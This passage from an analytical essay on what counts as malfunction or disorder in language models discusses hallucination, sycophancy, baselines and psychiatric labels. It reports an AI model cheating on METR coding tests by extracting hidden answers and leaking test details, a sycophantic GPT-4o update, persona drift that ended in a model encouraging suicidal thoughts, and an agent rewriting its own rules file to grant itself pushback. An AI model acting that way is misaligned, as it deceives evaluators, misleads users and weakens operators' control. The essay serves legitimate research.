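The trouble with this view is that it can count flattery and bluffing as functions of a model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, so a model can score higher by inventing something plausible than by admitting that it doesn't know. If training selected for these behaviors, this view implies that the version of GPT-4o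 that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery was working correctly.

The goblins lead to an even odder result. A goblin in a Nerdy answer would have a function, because OpenAI's scoring signal rewarded it there, but a goblin in any other answer would be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. A user who received the same sentence in both styles would have no reason to care about this difference.

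The training was surely meant to select helpful answers, and it surely selected flattery only because the raters were bad at recognising which answers were helpful. But a defender who relies on this is again defining the model's function by what the company intended rather than by what the training did.

A better defence is that natural selection has the same problem. It may have favoured traits that make people miserable, and we can say such a trait has a function without thinking anyone should preserve it. Similarly, what training rewarded often explains why a model behaves as it does, but that doesn't mean the model ought to behave that way.

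### Why models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best openly available models, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

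They trace such answers to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to match the text it is given. It learns spelling easily because spelling has patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why this leads to errors. Imagine using the model to sort statements, half of them true and half false, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. If it can't sort true birthdays from false ones, it can't reliably write true ones either. The exact result is:

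error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

Miscalibration measures how far off the model's probabilities are, and the first stage of training tends to keep it small. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will therefore answer at least 19% of birthday questions wrongly.

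They also estimate how many such facts a model can't know. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage. It makes these errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, and it could avoid them only by matching that text less well. So these errors don't show that the training failed by the standard of the first stage.

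The second stage could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that picks a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is better than zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit.

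They propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and should set the penalties to match. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is right with probability p then scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9. The random guess at a birthday now loses almost nine points on average, so the model does best to say "I don't know".

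The same guess from the same model can therefore be the best possible answer on one test and a terrible answer on another, because the tests have different standards for a good answer. Kalai stated his standard in the question, and all three replies failed it, however well guessing might do on the usual tests.

At least some of a language model's falsehoods seem avoidable, so its makers could not excuse them all as bad but unavoidable, like the exhaust from a petrol engine. *The System Hallucination Scale* reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates, by giving it a calculator and a list of questions with known answers and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. But Floridi and colleagues count an effect as avoidable only if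 the alternative is about as useful, and few people would swap a chatbot for that system. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites studies in which larger models were reasonably good at judging whether their own answers were right. This is better evidence, because it suggests that a model could decline to guess much more often and still be useful.

### Does cheating count as success?

Testers also have to decide what a model is supposed to do. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) explains as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete half the time. The tests were more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few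 minutes and a day.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it slipped code that revealed information about the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

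METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours but removed the data for several of the longest tasks. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

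The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and much of the gap comes from a decision about what the task was. A program that passes its tests by copying the expected answers is worthless to a customer who wants working software, so METR's usual rule is right in that case. But a security firm using the model to find holes in the test environment would count the same behaviour as a success.

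When a model cheats, the testers don't find out whether it could have completed the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may not be the limit of the model's skill, even under METR's usual rule. METR also thinks the prompts in its test setup can affect how often a model cheats, so the figure may describe the model under those prompts better than it describes the model in general.

### Could a model have standards of its own?

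Every standard so far has come from the people who make, use or test a model, but a living thing seems to have standards that nobody gave it. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, derives these from what an organism needs to stay alive, so they don't depend on a designer or on a comparison with other organisms. A body has to replace its sugar at a certain rate and pump its blood at a certain pace, and a part works as it should if it pushes the body hard enough in the direction these needs require. A heart that pumps too slowly is subfunctional, because it pushes in the right direction but too weakly. A part that doesn't push in the right direction is malfunctional, and a part that does nothing, or nothing that matters, is nonfunctional.

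Barandiaran's account is about living things, and it probably doesn't fit present language models, because a model's answers don't maintain the system that produces them in the way that a heartbeat maintains a body. If a heart stops, it dies along with the body, but if a chatbot invents someone's birthday, its weights don't change and the company's engineers keep the servers running.

Companies maintain models, and a company could keep a model's weights on a disk for decades without anyone asking the model a question. Someone might still argue that a model helps to keep itself in use by pleasing people, since companies withdraw models that users dislike. But that argument would give flattery a function again, because flattery can please users.

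A better candidate would be a program that had to earn the money to rent its own servers and that stopped running if it failed. Its answers would then help or hurt it regardless of any specification. But it could do well by that standard while treating its users badly, just as a tapeworm can be healthy while harming its host.

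## Can malfunction be defined as deviation from a baseline?

People disagree about what a model is supposed to do. We could try to define malfunction without settling that question by calling a model faulty whenever it departs from a baseline, meaning the earlier state, identical copy or population we compare it with.

Suppose a travel firm's chatbot has started recommending hotels that don't exist. Comparing it with other companies' chatbots would show whether the problem is unusual but not what caused it, because the chatbots differ in many ways. The firm could also look at its own chatbot's answers from last spring. But customers may have asked about Paris then and about remote villages in the autumn, and a model is more likely to invent a hotel in a village.

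The firm's best baseline is a stored copy of the model from before the latest round of training. The firm can repeatedly ask both models the same questions today. Schulz and Scheuber base their "cause criterion" on this comparison. Since the two models differ only in their history, any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from that history.

Doctors have no baseline this good. They can compare a patient with other people or with the patient's own past, but they can't examine the same person without the illness. Even an identical twin is a poor substitute for a copy, because twins lead different lives. Schulz and Scheuber describe how Connell reported in 1958 on 42 patients whose psychosis under amphetamine looked just like paranoid schizophrenia, and insisted that the drug was responsible. Experimenters later gave high doses to volunteers, who became psychotic within hours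 or days and recovered within days of stopping. The timing was good evidence, but experimenters had to make healthy people psychotic to get it.

The copy doesn't show which part of the history mattered. If the latest training added new travel guides and also rewarded longer answers, the firm would need further copies, each with only one of these changes. It would also have to find out whether the model had lost the ability to tell real hotels from invented ones, or still had this ability but guessed more readily. Schulz and Scheuber call the second a change of disposition.

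### The same arithmetic for a fault and an improvement

Suppose testers run the copy 1,000 times and see some behaviour in 20 runs, or 2%. They run the changed model 1,000 times and see it in 60 runs, or 6%. Two identical models would rarely give exactly equal counts, because models choose their words partly at random. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two rates typically varies by chance:

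√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0087

The gap is 0.04, or about 4.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tests, so something has changed. If the testers had run each model only 100 times and found the same percentages, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, and they couldn't have ruled out chance.

A change that makes a model leak private data more often is a fault, but a change that makes it refuse more often to help someone make a bomb is an improvement. We calculate deviation from the baseline the same way in both cases, so the calculation can't distinguish a fault from an improvement.

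The size of the gap doesn't measure how much the change matters, either. A model that switched from "sofa" to "couch" in nearly every answer would show a far larger gap, and hardly anyone would mind. A rise in dangerous medical advice from one reply in 10,000 to three would matter much more, but testers who ran each model 1,000 times would see no dangerous advice from either model about two times in three.

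### The search for healthy ranges

Doctors know the normal ranges for body temperature and blood pressure, and similar ranges for models would let us judge a model that has no stored copy to compare it with. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a medical science of AI models that would include such ranges. Much of its data comes from Agora-12, a simulated economy in which AI agents traded, formed alliances and tried to survive. Agora-12 recorded 24,923 decisions by 720 agents, but the agents all ran on four models, which is a tiny sample for setting normal ranges across models.

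One of the four, Mistral 7B, survived 95% of the time when its instructions gave it the role of a citizen but only 15% of the time as a merchant. Jeong classified this as a disorder but later withdrew the diagnosis because the simulation had put the model under strain, much as exercise on a treadmill can make a heart beat irregularly without it being diseased. Jeong also admits that Agora-12 had no definition of normal behavior, so its results could show that Mistral reacted more strongly than another model, but not that its reaction was excessive.

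Jeong gives two lists of conditions a trait must meet to count as a disorder. One includes a departure from the model's own baseline. The other omits this condition and requires harm to users, systems or other agents. Both require that the pattern impair the model's functioning, so deviation alone is not enough on either list.

A follow-up paper, Jeong's *MTI* (2026), was meant to supply the missing baseline. It scores models on four scales, including how much their answers vary with the setting and how well they perform under stress. But it covers only ten small models, which fall into eight different profiles. That is too few to apply medicine's usual rule, since the lowest 5% of ten models is half a model.

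Testing thousands of models would make the ranges more precise, but it wouldn't show that models within them are healthy. Jeong treats both ends of every scale as legitimate, since a model that adapts readily may suit one job and a steadier model another. A score therefore gives a model's position on a scale, but we need to know the model's job to judge whether that position is bad.

### Growth or drift?

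Jeong also describes an agent on OpenClaw, a platform for running AI agents, which kept its personality and rules in a file called SOUL.md. The agent compared versions of this file and reported 14 changes in 30 days. Its human operator had made two, and the agent had made the other twelve. It had deleted the phrase "eager to please" and given itself the right to push back against instructions. It asked whether this was growth or drift, and wrote that it did not know.

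The old file is an excellent baseline, because a comparison shows every altered word. According to Jeong, the model's weights never changed, so one could also run the same model with each version of the file to see what difference the edits made. But neither comparison would answer the agent's question. An operator who wants an assistant that argues back could call the change growth, while one who wants an obedient assistant could call it drift. Editing the file didn't break a rule, since the agent's instructions said the file was its own to develop.

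The case is very weak evidence of what AI agents do. Jeong calls it a single observation, and it relies on the agent's own report. M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), another report on the same agent, counts 23 edits in four weeks but doesn't identify the underlying model. It attributes 11 to upvotes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and only three to the agent's own initiative. The software logs every edit, but the agent decided what had prompted each one.

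A person may also have been more involved than the story suggests. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that configure Moltbook agents, though some give the agents a lot of latitude. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six phenomena that spread widely on the network and found that four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, such as posting at irregular times. The question about growth and drift is still a good one, even if a person suggested it.

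### Which models belong in the comparison?

Kingma's objection that choosing a reference class can itself be a value judgement also applies to AI models. Another problem is that there are few models to compare, because a handful of companies make most of the widely used ones.

It is also unclear whether we should count models or conversations. ChatGPT's current model is one among many if we count each model once, but it has a large effect on the average if we count conversations, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week by April 2025. A fault in that model could then be close to normal as soon as the company released the model.

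Models also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to health. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three models from Google, Alibaba and Meta while each played 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost. The main way a model's internal activity differed between characters was nearly the same in all three, with correlations above 0.92. Google's model showed almost the same pattern before it was trained as an assistant, which suggests that the pattern comes from the text that models learn from.

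Companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train new models on the answers of older ones. When three models make the same mistake, it may come from a shared source, as when three newspapers print the same agency report. Their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right, or even that models had to turn out this way.

Models also change much faster than human bodies. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If every company released a more flattering model next month, a model that had stayed the same would look unusually blunt. We could set the baseline at an earlier date, as Hausman might with the kidneys, but we would need a reason to think models were better then.

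### Common faults and rare successes

Comparing models with one another can also single out the wrong ones. Jeong cites a 2026 study by Peng and colleagues, SycoEval-EM, in which only a small minority of models consistently resisted pressure from users across clinical scenarios. A statistical criterion would flag those few models, even though they were the better ones by the standard of accurate medical advice. It would also flag a model that was the only one to find an error in a published proof.

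Jeong measured something similar in the ten small models. A tester disagreed with a model's stated opinion politely, then confidently, then by appealing to authority, then emotionally, and finally by questioning the model's competence. Little of this is a good reason for changing an opinion, yet the models gave up theirs at rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

Sycophancy is therefore common but not universal, and a company can't easily excuse it as unavoidable. The evidence is limited because the models were small, and the larger ones that most people use may behave differently. If every model gave in to every user, there would be no deviation to measure, but a patient who talked a chatbot into agreeing with a wrong diagnosis would be just as badly off.

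A model should change its answer when it receives relevant new information, so giving the same answer every time isn't always right either. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong describes a model that made the same prediction in 30 trials with altered inputs, which at first looked like robustness. To score the trials properly, a tester has to decide which alterations should have changed the answer.

### The GPT-4o update

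In April 2025, OpenAI had good baselines for an update to GPT-4o and still released a model that it withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff ran the model on stored questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and experienced testers talked to it. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. This is close to a comparison with an identical copy, because both versions are in use at the same time.

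Results on the stored tests were generally good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No pre-release check specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

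OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so the GPT‑4o update failed a specification standard. OpenAI also gave an evaluative reason, that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health and encourage them to rely on the model too much emotionally. It withdrew the update for these reasons, not because the update was unusual or unpopular. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

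The A/B test had detected a difference, but OpenAI took the users' approval as a sign that the difference was good. The expert testers came closer to the truth, but a harmless change in tone can also make a model feel slightly off, so their unease didn't show that the change was bad. Counting sycophantic replies from both versions would probably have exposed the problem, but someone would first have had to decide that sycophancy was worth counting.

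The episode also shows how hard it can be to find the cause within an update. This one combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a different use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To confirm this, the company would have to compare combinations of the changes, and even three changes give eight versions, counting the one with no changes.

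### Measuring drift from a model's usual character

Researchers have begun to measure what the testers may have sensed. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied a model's activity, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in its ordinary role as an assistant and while playing each of the 275 characters. They then took the difference between the average activity for the assistant and the average for the characters. They call this direction the assistant axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

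Lu and colleagues then had other AI models simulate users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

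A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. This kind of drift is therefore temporary, unlike the change in GPT-4o, which came from training.

To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues asked each model to play a character and then made a harmful request, such as for help with a ransomware attack. Models that had moved further from the assistant end complied more often. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, which makes distance a useful warning sign.

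But distance from the assistant persona can't be what makes a reply bad. An angel persona and a demon persona are about equally far from it, and the demon gives more harmful replies. Asking the model to write in a particular writer's voice also causes drift, and a novelist who asks for this would be disappointed if the model still sounded like an assistant.

Lu and colleagues also tried keeping models within a normal range by adjusting their activity whenever it fell below a cut-off on the axis. In two of the models, this reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60% without lowering the models' performance on tests of ability. The researchers tested cut-offs at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. The four candidates came from statistics,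 but Lu and colleagues needed standards of harm and ability to choose between them.

### What a baseline can establish

Suppose the travel firm finds that its chatbot invents a hotel in 6% of runs and the stored copy does so in 2%. The firm has detected a change, and if it has kept all sixteen versions released since the spring, it can also find out when the change began. It tests a version from the middle of the series, discards the half that can't contain the first bad version, and repeats this with the rest. If the higher rate appeared once and then persisted, four tests are enough to find the version where it began.

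The firm can then test whether the new travel guides caused the change by retraining the model without them. If the rate returns to 2%, the guides were responsible, at least in combination with the rest of the training. A doctor whose patient has become forgetful can't run a comparable test.

But the comparison can't detect a fault that was there from the start. If the copy also invented hotels in 6% of runs, the firm would find no difference, even if customers complained. Nor does the comparison show that 2% was acceptable. If each run were a booking, 20 of every thousand customers would have been sent to nonexistent hotels even before anything changed.

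## Can an AI system be addicted, anxious or impaired in its judgement?

Researchers can detect a change in a model by comparing it with a stored copy, but they still have to decide what to call the change. They often borrow terms from psychiatry, and have described language models as addicted, anxious, depressed and helpless. These terms mean much more than a difference from a baseline. If a chatbot is addicted in the way people are, it should have at least some of the features that make addiction an illness in people.

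### Chatbots at a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of the stake. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any whole number of dollars from 5 to 100. The researchers also varied the prompt, for example by stating the odds or asking the model to set itself a target, which gave 32 versions. Each model played each version 50 times under each betting rule.

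Clinicians look at how gamblers bet as well as how much they lose, so Lee and colleagues measured three habits. All three use r, the share of its current balance that the model bets in a round:

betting aggression = average of r over all rounds, counting any r above 1 as 1

loss chasing = average of max(0, (next r − r) ÷ r) over all losses that are followed by another bet

extreme betting = share of rounds in which r is at least 0.5

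Suppose a player bets $10 of $100 and loses, bets $30 of the remaining $90 and loses again, then bets $30 of the last $60 and stops. The values of r, the share of the balance bet each round, are 0.10, 0.33 and 0.50, so betting aggression is 0.31 and extreme betting is one round in three. r rises by 233% after the first loss and by 50% after the second, so loss chasing is about 1.42. The second rise occurs because the balance has shrunk, while the bet is still $30. Lee and colleagues therefore interpret loss chasing as exposure to risk after a loss, whether or not the bet itself grew.

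With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could choose how much to bet, every model went bankrupt more often, in 5% to 72% of games. After a single loss, r, the bet as a share of the balance, rose by an average of 58% with chosen bets and 10% with fixed bets. The shrinking balance could by itself explain the 10% rise, since a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of $90.

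Models that choose their own bets can bet more, which could by itself bankrupt them sooner. To control for this, Lee and colleagues gave three of the models the same maximum bet under two rules. The model either had to bet the maximum every round or could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over the three models, bankruptcy was still more common at every maximum when the models chose their bets, by between 7 and 45 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt through many moderate bets. With a maximum of $70, it bet only about $15 to $20 at a time, over 17 to 20 rounds.

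In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, went bankrupt in 2% of games when the rules set every stake at $70. The rate was 5% when the model chose one stake and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again every round. Most of the bankruptcies therefore seem to come from decisions after a loss, which is also when human gamblers chase their losses.

The comparison is imperfect because the fixed rule may have ended some games that the model would have continued. A player who loses $70 of $100 can't cover another $70 stake. In a further comparison, Llama went bankrupt in 6% of 100 games with a fixed stake and 82% with a revisable one, but it placed a bet in only 56 of the fixed-stake games. Counting only those 56 games raises the fixed-stake bankruptcy rate to about 11%, still far below 82%.

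All six models are small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would gamble. Lee and colleagues state that "addiction-like" describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that a model experiences craving or withdrawal.

### By what standard is the betting irrational?

Lee and colleagues judge the bets by their expected value, which is a normative criterion. Every dollar bet returns 90 cents on average, so a player who wants the highest average balance should stop before the first bet. If all six models had bet everything in every game, their behaviour would have been statistically normal for the group but would still have failed this criterion.

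A bet that is irrational by one standard of rational choice can be rational by another. Suppose a player needs $300 by tonight and has no use for any smaller sum. Betting the whole $100 at once gives a 30% chance of success, while betting $10 at a time gives only about an 8% chance, because the losses add up over a long game. Betting everything is sensible for this player, although it would count as extreme betting. A tourist who happily pays $20 for an hour at the machines isn't necessarily irrational either.

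Neither excuse fits the models well. Nobody told them that they needed $300, and there is no sign that they played for fun. Half of the prompts included an instruction to maximise the final balance, but this didn't narrow the gap in bankruptcies between free and fixed bets. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap in every model that had one.

This suggests that the models could at least partly apply the standard but often didn't unless asked. Schulz and Scheuber describe agents that lost an ability because they relied too heavily on their earliest training and later learned the rest of their task less well than identical agents. The gambling looks more like a disposition, meaning what a machine does rather than what it can do, though nobody has shown that the models' abilities were fully intact.

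In a second experiment, the models chose each round between leaving and three gambles that all lost money on average. Prompts that told a model to set its own goals roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, and made the models choose the riskiest gamble more often. That shift alone is weak evidence of irrationality, because a risky gamble can be the best way to reach a high target. In 25% to 37% of games with these prompts, a model stated a goal and then raised it during play, which is harder to explain as rational. This almost never happened without the prompts.

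Someone who promises to stop at $150 and then decides to hold out for $200 has failed to meet their own standard. If impaired judgement means falling short of a standard of rational choice, the models' judgement was impaired in these games. Addiction also requires an urge that the person can't control, which the experiment did not establish because it measured only bets.

### GPT-4 and the anxiety questionnaire

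Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that measures how anxious people feel at the moment. It has twenty items, such as "I am tense", each scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. In people, a total of up to 37 indicates little or no anxiety, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety. GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average with the questionnaire alone. When a first-person story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush, came before the questionnaire, the average rose to 67.8. With a relaxation exercise between the story and the questionnaire, the average was 44.4.

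Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores and say that language models can't experience emotions as people do. But they also write that emotional text negatively affects GPT-4 and that relaxation exercises might help manage its state. It is hard to see what state there was to manage, because they sent each of the twenty items in a separate request, with the whole story pasted in front of it, so no answer could influence the next. By contrast, a person who fills in the form after a car accident has the same fear throughout and may still have it the next day.

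This state existed only in the model's context, so GPT-4 would have scored about 31 again once the researchers left out the story. There was no lasting condition for the relaxation text to treat.

Schulz and Scheuber raise the more basic doubt that GPT-4 might simply have continued each text in line with other writing about ambushes and relaxation. To test this, they asked models from three other companies to forecast how a person who had read the same texts would score. All three said they didn't know the study. The models correctly predicted the rise and fall in the score and their approximate sizes, though not the score for every combination of texts.

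The result was therefore predictable without supposing that GPT-4 had anything resembling anxiety. But the forecasts don't rule out such a state, because a model with one might give the same answers. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on several models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. They regard this as a reason to study what happens inside that model, not as evidence that the texts calmed it.

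### Ruling out other explanations

The forecast is part of what Schulz and Scheuber call the alternatives criterion. Before we attribute a change in a machine to a process that people also have, we have to rule out other possible causes. They take this idea from neuropsychology, where a low score on a memory test can come from a brain injury, poor concentration or faking. A tester can catch some fakers by offering two answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so someone who scores far lower probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

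For a language model, the most important alternative explanation is that it is extrapolating from its training text. If the text that induced the state is in the context, another model can test this by reading the same text and forecasting the behaviour. If the change is in the weights, there is no such text, so Schulz and Scheuber propose using a "told copy" instead. This is the model as it was before the training, with the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy behaves in the same way, a description is enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, the training did something that the description couldn't, provided the copy can use such descriptions.

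Researchers also need to rule out other explanations. The model may be playing a character it learned from text, or it may tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. A change to its weights may also have damaged it generally, in which case it would do badly at unrelated tasks too.

How a state comes about can matter even when the behaviour looks the same. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some people received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups showed fear when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the first two groups still showed fear, but the people who had only been told about the shock did not. GPT-4 was in a similar position to the people who had only been told.

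The gambling study is stronger in this respect because each model's own bets led to its wins and losses. But half of the prompts suggested that the machine might have hidden patterns, and Schulz and Scheuber point out that the models' reasoning showed the most signs of an illusion of control under those prompts. Lee and colleagues tried to rule out imitation by showing models an example game in which the player kept raising the stakes. This increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons. The test isn't very convincing, though, because the models had probably already read about many gamblers who tried to win back their losses, and one more example may have made little difference.

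Lee and colleagues have better evidence from inside two of the models. They computed the difference between a model's internal activity when it bet a lot and when it bet little. Adding this difference to the model's activity while keeping the prompt the same changed how much it bet, so the prompt can't explain the change. The difference might still represent a reckless character that the model learned from stories, and checking this would need a separate test.

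Whether the alternatives criterion matters depends on what we want to know. It matters to a psychiatrist who wants to test a treatment on a model before offering it to patients. An investment firm needs only a standard for good investment decisions, because if its model chases losses, the firm loses money even if the model does so only because novels are full of gamblers who do.

### Which human process is it?

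Even if researchers exclude every alternative explanation, they still have to show which human process the machine shares, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Under the correspondence criterion, they must name a theory of the condition in humans and its rivals, then find an experiment in which the theories predict different results.

Research on learned helplessness shows why resemblance isn't enough. Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs couldn't stop. When the dogs were later able to end the shocks, they didn't. For decades, the usual explanation was that they had learned that nothing they did made a difference. But passivity might instead be an animal's default response to prolonged shocks, which it learns to suppress if it can end them. Both explanations fit all the shock experiments.

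Amat and colleagues tested the two theories by silencing part of the frontal cortex in rats while the rats ended their shocks by turning a wheel. These rats were in control, so they had no opportunity to learn helplessness. Yet the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supports the theory that passivity is the default, and that rats need this part of the brain to suppress it, over the theory that helplessness has to be learned.

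Schulz and Scheuber explain how to run a similar test on compulsivity, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences. One theory of obsessive-compulsive disorder is that patients have a weak grasp of which action leads to which outcome, so their goals can't guide them properly. Another is that repetition builds habits strong enough to override their goals. Experimenters can test whether a goal or a habit drives an action by making its reward worthless. If a button gives you chocolate and you learn that the chocolate has gone off, you will stop pressing it if you were doing so for the chocolate, but may continue if you were doing so out of habit.

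Gillan and colleagues found that patients were more likely than healthy people to keep responding for worthless rewards, and knew less about which response earned which reward. They took this to show that goals controlled the patients' behaviour too weakly and that the patients relied too much on habit. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people through very long training and failed each time, which counts against the habit theory.

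Researchers could compare the theories in a machine by training one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, then making the reward worthless. If the agent's control by goals is weak, both copies should keep responding and encode little information about which response earns what. If habit is the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and it should still encode that information. Researchers could also disable the pathway that links a cue directly to a response, which should stop the pointless responses if they come from habit but not if they come from weak control by goals.

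The last test is the most informative for a language model, because the model may have read how people with strong habits behave. Silencing a pathway changes the network without changing what the model has read. Nobody has yet run this experiment, and it would be difficult because the parts of current models are hard to tell apart. Even a clear result would show only that a theory describes something sufficient to produce compulsive behaviour in that agent. Researchers would still need to learn whether it explains patients' behaviour.

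### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. The studies did best on the cause criterion, which uses an identical copy as the baseline. Eleven met it in full. Another 25 met it in part, often because they had a suitable copy but measured only an output such as a questionnaire score.

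None of the studies of machines that had learned from text ruled out extrapolation from that text as an explanation. Schulz and Scheuber classify 27 of the induced states as untested for this. Nine other studies had no effect that extrapolation could explain, either because the agents had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input. The remaining seven studies did not induce a state.

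Only three studies compared a theory of a human condition with its rivals, and none reached a conclusive result. In one, on disorganised speech in psychosis, neither of the two theories fitted the results on its own. Another, on depression, counted symptoms without first working out what each theory predicted.

The third was a preprint by Schulz on learned helplessness, which used sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster than the other in all sixteen pairs. This design is much closer to the animal experiments than a questionnaire is, but it had no told copy, so it doesn't rule out extrapolation.

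The audit's own weakness is that two language models did the rating and no person checked it. The models agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43 studies, but two models can make the same mistake. The central finding is easier to trust than the individual ratings, because a reader can check whether a study included a forecast or a told copy.

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that a model could carry out the computations behind a mental disorder. On this view, researchers can extend a theory of the disorder to machines without assuming that machines have experiences or bodies. They then have to find the computations inside the model and show that these have a similar structure in different settings and produce the behaviour. This would be much better evidence than a questionnaire, but researchers would still need to test it against rival theories.

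### Catalogues of machine disorders

Researchers have begun to name and classify machine disorders. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) lists 32 in seven groups. They include "Obsessive-Computational Disorder", in which a system gets stuck in pointless loops of reasoning, and "Existential Anxiety", in which it expresses fear of being shut down. *M-CARE* groups 20 cases into five categories, and *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) lists 45 disorders.

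The first two catalogues use psychiatric terms without claiming that machines are literally ill. *Psychopathia Machinalis* describes its terms as analogies. *M-CARE* calls the likeness structural, meaning that the behaviour has the same pattern as a human symptom. In one of its cases, a model's instructions overrode 540 signals that contradicted them. *M-CARE* calls this a "persistent delusion" but denies that the model experienced one in the psychiatric sense.

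*Medicine for artificial intelligence* goes further, and holds that we can define disease in AI just as we can in humans. But it counts any classifiable anomaly or aberrant behaviour as a disease, even without a failed function or harm, so its definition would include the goblins. The same paper compares addiction with wireheading, in which an AI system maximises its own reward signal. Even if the two look alike, they may have different causes, just as the two theories about helpless dogs predicted similar behaviour from different causes.

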